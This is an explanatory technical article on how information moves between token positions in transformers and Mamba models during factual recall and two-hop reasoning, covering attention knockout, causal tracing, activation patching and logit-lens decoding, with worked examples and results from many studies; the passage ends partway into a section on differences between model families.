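# Tracing how information moves between token positions in factual recall and multi-step reasoning

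## How information moves inside a transformer, and what counts as composition

Information-flow analysis is the study of how a neural network moves information from parts of its input to the place where it produces an answer. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. Most of the work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Researchers use short prompts with one correct continuation. Some prompts require a single fact ("Beats Music is owned by"), and others require two facts chained together ("The spouse of the performer of Imagine is"). A model that answers a chained question correctly may have retrieved one fact and used it to retrieve the next, or it may have stored the final answer during training.

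### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A token's position is its place in the input. The model holds a vector for each position and revises these vectors layer by layer. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the prompt's last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

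Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the revision at one position, leaving out bias terms and normalisation, as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The starting vector x(0) is the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is.

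Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so x(l) is the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and adds to. A contribution persists unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 20 can still use a fact written at layer 5, and researchers can look for that fact in the layers between.

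The MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. In most models its input is x(l−1) + a(l), but in GPT-J, a 2021 model used in much of the early work, it is x(l−1) alone. Either way, the MLP layer uses only the vector at its own position, so it can turn a representation of a name into a representation of things associated with that name, but it cannot move information between positions.

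### Attention

Attention does the moving. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position r, the head compares the query at r with the key at each position c:

A(r, c) = softmax over c of [ q(r) · k(c) / √n + M(r, c) ]

The number n is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive or zero and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at r.

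M is the causal mask. Its entries are zero when c is at or before r and minus infinity when c comes after r. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so each position can attend to itself and earlier positions but not to later ones. Attention knockout, the blocking method used for many later findings, sets additional entries of M to minus infinity.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and its values and output matrix determine what it carries over. A large attention weight is therefore a poor measure of how much information moved. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) note in *MicroLens* that a token with a high weight contributes little if its value vector is small.

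### One fact

In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by", and the attribute, which the model should produce next, is "Apple". The embedding of the last token, "by", contains nothing about Beats Music, and the MLP layers at that position have no access to the earlier tokens. Any information about the subject that the model needs for its answer must therefore reach "by" through attention, either directly from the subject's positions or indirectly through the positions of "is" or "owned".

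Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Music" cannot depend on the words "is owned by" that follow it. The vector is identical whether the rest of the prompt is about the owner, the founder or the headquarters, so the model cannot use the relation to choose which attribute to look up at that position. The architecture allows the model either to build up a vector at "Music" that covers many attributes and select one at a later position, or to pass the subject's identity to the last position and look up the owner there. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation comes first, so the vector at "Music" can depend on it.

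### Two facts and the bridge entity

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The prompt chains two facts: the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, and the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono. "Imagine" is the source entity, Yoko Ono is the target entity, and John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. The question has the form g(f(x)), where f is "performer of" and g is "spouse of".

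On the step-by-step route, the model computes the bridge entity f(x) and then uses it to find g(f(x)). In direct retrieval, the model reaches the target without computing the bridge entity, as though "spouse of the performer of" were one relation with its own stored answers. A model trained on many texts about the song that mention Yoko Ono could answer this way. Both routes produce the same next token, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. Only the step-by-step route would extend to pairs of facts that never occurred together in training.

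Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions that the model could answer through shortcuts. For example, they would discard "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still produced "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is", which would indicate a guess at a popular name, or after "The spouse of Imagine is", which would indicate a direct association between the song and the person. These filters cannot rule out that the model stored a link between the full phrase and the answer.

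Models often fail to chain facts that they can recall one at a time. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap, measured as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong when it answers both single hops correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as going from a park to its country to that country's capital, with 100 examples of each. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that write out reasoning before answering did better. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, and 49% for GPT-4o against 18% for o4-mini. However, these lower figures are little evidence of what happens inside a single pass through the layers, because a model that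 writes out its reasoning can put the bridge entity into its own input.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for the largest current systems. The pattern has persisted in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in a test with 20 chains, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B correctly answered nearly every single-hop question but only 11 or 12 of the chained questions in their first phrasing. The wrong answer was typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

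The size of the gap does not show which route a model takes to an answer, so separating the routes requires examining the model's internal computation. A model can close the gap by storing more final answers. It can also fail after completing the first hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models retrieved the bridge entity correctly, but the higher layers often did not use it.

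### Three tools

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, as if the model had to predict from that layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as softmax(W h), where h is the vector and W is the output matrix. A researcher might apply the lens at the position of "Imagine" and check whether "John" or "Lennon" ranks high. The lens is an approximation. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that later layers use may not rank high at all, especially in early layers.

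Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts the vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder "x", whose vector they replaced with the one under study. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding him. The inserted vector is the only information the model receives from the original prompt, but the layers after the insertion can still add knowledge. A successful decoding therefore shows that the model can get from this vector to John Lennon, not necessarily that the vector already represented him.

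Activation patching changes the model's computation instead of decoding it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one vector replaced by its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts name the Colosseum but one asks for its city and the other for its country, patching shows where the model selects the attribute but not how it processes the landmark. Path patching is a narrower version that lets the change reach only one chosen component.

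Copying a vector from an intact run into a disrupted one tests whether the vector is enough to restore the answer, while copying a disrupted vector into an intact run tests whether the original vector is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, but disrupting that output breaks the answer. A study that only restored vectors would therefore miss the head. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is disrupted could also change the conclusions about a model.

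### Present, moved, used

It is easy to confuse where information is present, where it travels, and whether the model uses it. Zahedi and colleagues describe a case in which these differ. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They decoded the model's vectors with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts a vector for the average effect of the layers above it.

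With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" is among the five top-ranked words at the position of "Dallas" from layer 6. At the last position, it appears at layer 23, followed by "Austin" at layer 26. Across the 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly, the state became readable at the city's position at a median of layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with the logit lens, so using the logit lens alone would place this step far too late.

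Zahedi and colleagues copied whole vectors from a question about Oakland into the same question about Dallas. Replacing the vector at "Dallas" changed the answer through layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on. Replacing the vector at the last position had no effect through layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 on. The information that decides the answer therefore moves from "Dallas" to the last position at about layer 25.

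To test which copy of the state the model uses, Zahedi and colleagues removed the "Texas" component of a vector and added a "California" component. At the city's position, this edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last position, where "Texas" was just as readable, it produced the new capital in at most 8%, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". They conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's position, not from the copy at the last position.

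The successful edit is better evidence than the failed one, because an edit can fail by pushing in the wrong direction, not only because the model doesn't use the information. In the same study, edits of this kind almost never worked for antonyms and translations, even though copying the whole vector succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases.

The evidence is mixed for cities outside the United States. The capital became readable at the last position no later than the country in 77% of questions, which looks like direct retrieval. But replacing the country at the city's position produced the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. The edit added the new country at four times the strength of what it removed, so it may show a route the model can use under a strong edit rather than the one it normally uses.

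Researchers draw on five kinds of evidence, and none of them settles all three questions.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Interpret internal vectors with the logit lens, Patchscopes or similar tools | Where information is present |
| Blocking | Stop chosen positions from attending to others | Where information travels, if the answer depends on that connection |
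| Replacing | Swap vectors between runs, or along one path only | Whether the model uses what a vector holds; with path patching, also the route it takes |
| Controlled training | Train a model on selected facts and withhold their combinations | Whether a model can use one fact to find another, because it cannot have memorised the combined answer |
| Behavioural tests | Ask questions whose final answers are unlikely to occur in the training text | Whether direct retrieval could explain a correct answer, but not where anything happens inside |

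## Blocking attention between positions: the knockout experiment on facts

If information about Beats Music can reach the last position only through attention, removing the attention connection that carries it should impair the model's answer. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to test this and find where critical information travels. Causal tracing, an earlier method, is used instead to find the internal vectors that hold the information.

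### The procedure

The researcher picks a receiving position r and one or more source positions c. In "Beats Music is owned by", r would be "by", and the sources could be "Beats" and "Music". In a chosen layer, the researcher then changes the mask before the softmax:

M(r, c) = −∞ for every source c, in every attention head

Attention in that layer then carries no information directly from the sources to r. The prompt stays the same, and all other positions can still attend to the sources.

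Blocking one layer often has little effect, because neighbouring layers can carry the same information. The researcher therefore blocks the connection in a window of several consecutive layers, records the probability of the answer, and repeats the run with the window at a different depth. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, write the effect as

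relative change = (P′ − P) / P

P is the probability of the model's answer token before the block, and P′ is its probability after the block. A fall from 0.90 to 0.36 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 are both changes of −60%, so the measure doesn't show whether the model would now give a different answer.

Some later studies use other measures. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in the answer's average log probability by the size of the original value. A positive result means the blocked text had been making the correct answer less likely. Percentages on this scale can't be compared with percentages on the probability scale.

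### A worked example

Suppose one head at the last position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source positions. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the attention weights.

| Source position | Score | Weight before | Weight after blocking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

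The weights must still sum to one, so the two remaining weights roughly triple. In general, if the blocked positions had a total weight of w, knockout multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − w).

The effect on the head's output depends on the value vectors. Let m(blocked) be the weighted average of the blocked values and m(kept) the weighted average of the others. For fixed inputs to the layer, the weighted sum changes by

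w × [m(kept) − m(blocked)]

Suppose the three values, measured along a direction that favours "Apple", are 5, 1 and 0. The head's output in that direction is 3.57 before the block and 0.73 after it. Deleting the first term without rescaling the others would leave 0.24.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares these two ways of removing tokens. Rescaling can keep the output close to the original when the kept and discarded values have similar averages, even if the discarded tokens had a large share of the weight. It can also increase the error. So a drop in the answer's probability may come from the loss of the source, the extra weight on other tokens, or both.

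### The experiment on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The prompts were short factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, with the attribute left for the model to complete. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the respective model completed correctly.

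For each prompt, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, to all other earlier tokens, or to itself. They treated the tokens outside the subject as the relation. They blocked attention across a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, slightly under a fifth of each model's layers, and centred the window on each layer in turn.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues conclude that information from the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject does.

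The shape of the curves supports this interpretation. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject does little harm in early layers if the last position can still attend to the subject later, or in very late layers if the information has already moved. The damage peaks where the blocked window covers the layers that transfer the information and no later layer can make up for the loss. The curves are evidence of when the information moves, but they don't show whether it is the subject's identity, a collection of its attributes or the answer itself.

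To narrow down the source, Geva and colleagues ran a second experiment in GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the last position to all subject positions except one. The prediction usually survived when the last position could still attend to the final subject token, such as "Music" in "Beats Music". When they blocked that token and left an earlier one open, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This fits the causal mask, because the final subject token is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name. It is also where the model builds up the subject's attributes, a process called subject enrichment.

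### The restriction to correct answers

Because the sample contains only correct completions, the results describe successful recall and do not show where recall fails when the model answers wrongly. The correct token also already ranks first in every prompt, so any disturbance is more likely to lower its probability than to raise it. A drop is therefore weak evidence that a connection carries the needed fact, though it is better evidence if it depends on the source and the depth of the window.

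The measured token may also be only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". In that case, the measurement would not detect a change to the rest of the name.

Attention can carry a strong signal from the subject to the last position even when the model's answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the size of the vector that attention carries between these positions in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, this vector was large for correct answers and for false answers built on real associations with the subject. It was smaller for false answers unrelated to what the model had learned about the subject. The study didn't block this attention, so it doesn't show how much the answers depend on it.

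### The first token

In many transformers, attention heads place a large weight on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. If a head has 90% of its weight on the first token, blocking that token multiplies every other weight by ten, which can disrupt the head even if the token holds no relevant fact.

Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first position usually caused a substantial drop, so they repeated the experiment with that position left open. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained, so the sequence still holds, but a substantial part of the original 60% drop came from blocking the first position.

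In some prompts, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", part of the relation comes before the subject. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens had a larger effect on these prompts than on prompts that begin with the subject, and the effect was spread across all the layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first position. The subject's information still moved to the last position in the same range of layers for both kinds of prompt.

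One way to limit the disturbance is to leave the sink in place. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to all tokens except the first and the current one, so that the altered model still works reasonably normally.

### Information that takes another route

Blocking attention in layers 20 to 28 cannot undo a transfer at layer 10, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. Geva and colleagues call this problem information leakage. They reply that blocking a range of layers reduces the leakage, and that a connection is critical if removing it damages the answer, even if some information also crossed elsewhere.

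The second reply works for large drops but not for flat curves. If blocking a connection changes nothing, the information may have crossed earlier, or another route may have replaced the blocked connection. Even a large drop can underestimate the connection's normal contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for a removed one, an effect called self-repair.

Blocking attention from one position to another at every layer stops direct transfer between them, but information can still travel through an intermediate token. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" can attend to "Music" in one layer, and "by" can attend to "owned" in a later one. Subject information then reaches "by" even if "by" never attends to "Beats" or "Music".

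In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) describe this relay in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They gave it 250 pairs of an image and a yes/no question, with the question either before or after the image. They then blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers.

With the question after the image, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. The model could still use the question, because the tokens between the question and the answer position had attended to it freely. Abhinandan and colleagues therefore interpret the fall of 0.056 as the contribution of the direct connection beyond what arrived through other tokens. The question's total influence could be much larger.

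When the question came before the image, blocking the same connection had no significant effect, but blocking the direct connection from the image to the answer position lowered accuracy by 0.096. When the question came last, blocking the image's direct connection had no effect. The model did not need that connection in this case, but it could still have used the image indirectly.

The order that Geva's group found is harder to interpret because tokens can relay information from earlier tokens. When a prompt begins with the subject, the later relation tokens can pick up information about it. Blocking attention to the relation tokens may then remove this subject information as well as the relation information. When the relation comes first, the subject tokens can likewise carry relation information. Fierro and colleagues conclude from their own knockout results that this analysis alone cannot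 determine the path of relation information.

### The width of the window

Information can easily bypass a narrow window of blocked layers, but a wide window makes it harder to tell which layers matter. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. They found the early relation site and the later subject site across these widths, with larger drops for wider windows. In GPT-2 XL, however, blocking the relation at a single layer made no significant difference. They suggest that several layers process the relation's information, so the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

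Later studies report the same trade-off on other tasks. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tested six window widths on a speaker-recognition task with models that process sound and video. Windows of 1 and 3 layers gave shallow, noisy drops. A window of 11 layers spread the drop so widely that it no longer showed where the transfer ended. The study used 7 layers, partly because a wider window would have covered too much of its 28-layer models.

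*VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that choose a robot's actions from images and instructions, also uses a window to limit the bypass through residual connections. In *Instruction Anchor* (2026), varying the window width in Qwen2.5-VL-7B slightly changed the effect sizes but not the overall pattern.

A peak at a given layer thus refers to a group of neighbouring layers. Geva's group plots each result at the centre of its window, but the Mamba study discussed below plots it at the first layer. With a window of 9 layers, the same finding would therefore appear four layers apart.

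Comparing the effect of blocking one layer with that of blocking several can show how information transfer is distributed across layers. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked one type of connection in a 28-layer model and measured how often the model then made a particular error. Blocking layers 14 to 17 lowered the error rate by about 51 percentage points. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered it by 41 points, the largest effect of any single layer. Layer 16 carried much of the information, but other layers could carry part of it.

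### Control connections

Blocking any connection puts the model in a state it did not encounter in training. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of blocking the connection under study with the effect of blocking others that should not matter. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked a random stretch of text the same size as the question and found changes of 0.008 or less.

Such a control is hard to run on short factual prompts, because nearly every token belongs to the subject or the relation. The GPT-2 and GPT-J experiment mainly compares the effects of blocking attention between the same positions at different depths. This makes general damage a less likely explanation of the peaks, although some layers could be more fragile than others regardless of what information they carry.

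The study by Khan and colleagues has more thorough controls. It examines Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. Laya computes each option's score at a marker token in front of that option. The researchers moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the originally correct name, even though it was now paired with a wrong option's description.

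A fine-tuned version of Laya made this error on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate to 16.2%. With the original names in place, the block hardly changed accuracy (90.3% to 90.0%), so the drop in errors was not due to general damage to the model.

Khan and colleagues then blocked six other types of connection, including the marker's connections to the question, the input text and the other options, and those between names and descriptions. None of these changed the error rate by more than 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window. Blocking the marker from its own description raised the error rate from 75.0% to 90.6% on two groups of questions that were not used to select components. The marker apparently draws on both the name and the description in these layers, and the two compete when they don't match.

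Activation patching also showed that the information moves from the names to the markers around the layers that the knockout identified. Copying the markers' vectors from the run with the original names restored almost none of the lost margin before layer 13 but most of it from layer 16 on. Copying the name tokens' vectors worked best before that point and had no effect by layer 24.

This evidence comes from synthetic questions and a single architecture, in which positions can attend in both directions, so the layer numbers are not evidence about factual recall in GPT-style models. The study is more useful as an example of experimental design. Before the experiments, its authors predicted that the markers would pick up the names in the first third of the network, and they were wrong. This is a reason to test windows at every depth instead of only where a theory predicts the transfer.

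*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) studies how models associate a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with the matching identity in a prompt. Blocking the identity's attention to the item in only two or three heads per model weakened the association by 9% to 23% across eight models. None of 400 trials with randomly chosen heads from the same layers produced as large an effect.

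But blocking the attention of the unrelated identity strengthened the association by 5% to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. Part of the reason may be that the blocked attention weight moves to other tokens. The unrelated identity may also normally compete with the correct one. In either case, the comparison is informative because the two blocks had opposite effects, even though the control also affected the model.

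### The same experiment on Mamba models

Mamba models have no attention. Each layer passes information forward through an internal state, which it updates at every token:

next state = A × current state + B × current input

output = C × current state

A, B and C are matrices whose values can depend on the current token. The influence of one token on a later one is a product of the B at the earlier token, the A matrices in between, and the C at the later token. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set this product to zero for chosen pairs of tokens. Because this calculation has no softmax, removing one token's influence does not increase the influence of the others in that layer.

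They compared GPT-2 XL with Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 CounterFact facts that all the models answered correctly, using windows of 9 layers. They found similar patterns when they tested each model on every fact it could answer.

The late transfer from the subject appeared in all four models. Stopping information from the subject from reaching the last position in the upper-middle layers consistently lowered the answer's probability. Neither GPT-2's softmax nor its sensitivity to the first token can explain the result on its own, since the Mamba models have neither.

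GPT-2 XL depended on the relation tokens most in its earliest layers, but the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. Recalling a fact therefore does not always require using the relation first.

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself near the end of the network caused an unexpected, sharp rise in the probability of the correct answer. In Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1 regardless of where it had started. Endy and colleagues leave this result unexplained and note that knockout does not reproduce a natural state of the model, so a change in probability could have causes other than missing information. Missing information is a more plausible explanation for the drops from blocking the subject, because those drops are localised.

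Mamba's structure allows a finer test of which features carry information about the subject. Within a layer, some features lose past information quickly and others retain it longer. When Endy and colleagues blocked the slowest-decaying third of the features, the drop was nearly as large as when they blocked all of them. Blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

They also found that window width can distort comparisons between model sizes. The smallest models seemed far more sensitive to knockout, but the 9-layer window covered 37.5% of their layers. With narrower windows, these models behaved more like the larger ones.

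### Later transformers and other languages

Endy and colleagues repeated the test on three variants of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. In all five, subject information moved to the last position in the upper-middle layers, as it had in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking the last position from attending to itself had little effect, probably because the residual stream already carries that position's vector forward. Nearly all five models were sensitive to blocking the first token. The researchers do not list an early transfer of information from the relation among the features the models share.

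Fierro and colleagues tested three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, on facts in several languages, blocking attention in windows that covered 18% of the layers. In all three models, the subject's information mattered most in the later layers. The results for non-subject tokens differed from the earlier account. In XGLM, blocking these tokens did the most damage in the early layers, but they continued to matter until the last layer. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the late layers.

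These studies, like the original one, count every token outside the subject as part of the relation. That group includes words that help with grammar or formatting, so blocking it does not isolate the effect of the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) marks the relation words by hand. There, blocking either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. This is consistent with information moving directly from both sources, but it does not clearly show that the relation comes first.

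Later work has therefore confirmed the late transfer from the subject across several model families, but it has also shown that relation information does not always move before subject information. The newest text models named in these factual-recall experiments, Llama 3 and EuroLLM, date from 2024. The 2026 studies described here show that knockout works on newer systems, but they apply it to other tasks, including questions about images, robot control and negation, and do not repeat the factual-recall experiment.

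## What the MLP layers add at the subject: restoring and removing layer outputs

Attention knockout shows that the answer depends on the vector at the final subject token, but not what that vector contains or which layers built it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" starts as the embedding of an ordinary English word, and some layers must add information about a particular company. Researchers look for these layers in two ways. In causal tracing, they damage the subject and restore internal vectors to see which ones bring the answer back. In sublayer removal, they leave the prompt intact and set the output of MLP or attention layers to zero. The first results from both methods are for GPT-2 and GPT-J, and later work has changed part of the account.

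### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching in which noise disrupts the subject. After a clean run of GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names. They then repeat the noisy run with one clean vector restored and compute

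total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, noise)

indirect effect = P(answer, noise with one vector restored) − P(answer, noise)

A large indirect effect means that this one vector is enough to recover part of the answer.

Across 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring vectors at the last position in the final layers also had large effects, as expected so close to the output.

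Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, and attention outputs recovered 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now helped little, while restoring one from higher layers still worked. The low-layer vectors had helped only because later MLP layers processed them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change.

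They concluded that middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact.

The last subject token is not always decisive. In the traces, the model retrieves the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" at "Windows", and its prediction of where "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters does not depend on "Electric". In both names, the first word is enough to identify the company.

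The size of the middle-layer peak also depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Restoring several layers together also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, so a group of layers may do something together that no single layer does.

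The choice of metric also affected how concentrated the effect was at the last subject token. With swapped subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when the study measured probability, but only 1.22 times when it measured the difference between the scores of the correct and the substituted answer. With noise and the second metric, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. The study recommends swapping subjects where possible, because noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, but it does not call the noise results illusory.

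### Removing layer outputs

Causal tracing measures whether the model recovers the requested answer. To find out what else the vector at the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

To score such lists automatically, they searched English Wikipedia for paragraphs that mention the subject, split the text into tokens, and dropped duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. This left an average of about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. The attributes rate is then

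attributes rate = (top-50 tokens that are among the candidates) / 50

The candidates make up about 2% of the model's roughly 50,000-token vocabulary, so a random selection would score about 2%. The metric is loose, since any uncommon word from the retrieved paragraphs counts, even if it doesn't state a fact about the subject.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last position. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the lists for the hockey player Mark Messier contain words such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers" by layer 35.

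The logit lens is less accurate in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise. Geva and colleagues reply that the rate keeps rising in the last layers, where the lens is more accurate. The subject's embeddings alone account for little of the final rate. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token embedding of a subject scored 19.3% on average, and the mean of the subject's embeddings scored 4.1%.

To find the source of the attributes, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40, then did the same with the attention outputs. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% (for example, from 50% to 6%), while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends.

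Geva and colleagues also examined individual vectors that the MLP layers add. One vector from layer 20, active at "Beats Music", promotes "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". They found such examples by manual inspection and did not measure how common they are.

In a separate experiment, Geva and colleagues tested whether the model uses the enriched vector to answer, which the attributes rate doesn't measure. They gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, before most of the enrichment. Attention then produced the correct attribute up to 50% less often, so the model depends on what the intervening layers add.

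### Early or middle layers

Meng and colleagues emphasise the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasise the early ones. The two results are compatible because restoring a layer's output and removing it highlight different parts of the same chain of computation.

Suppose that an early MLP layer at "Music" writes a feature that identifies the company Beats Music, and a middle MLP layer responds to this feature by writing "Apple". In a noisy run, restoring the middle layer's clean output supplies "Apple" directly. Restoring only the early layer's output supplies the identifying feature, but the residual stream still contains noise from the embeddings, so the middle layer may not respond by writing "Apple". Removal has the opposite bias, toward the early layer, because removing the early output also eliminates the middle layer's contribution, while removing the middle output leaves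 the early one in place.

Meng and colleagues' test supports this explanation. When they held MLP outputs at their corrupted values, they found that vectors from the lowest layers helped only if later MLP layers could process them. Removing the early layers therefore shows that enrichment requires them, but not that their weights store the attributes. The early layers could instead prepare the input for layers that do.

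Some of the 88% may also come from general damage to the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* notes that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, so removing it would disrupt much more than factual recall.

The two groups also measured different outcomes. Meng's group measured the probability of one requested answer, while Geva's counted words related to the subject, most of which don't answer the prompt. Their plots also make the layers seem further apart than they are, because they label windows differently. Meng and colleagues plot a window covering layers 10 to 19 at layer 14, while Geva and colleagues plot it at layer 10.

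### Differences between model families

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied both methods to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model on 100 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly.

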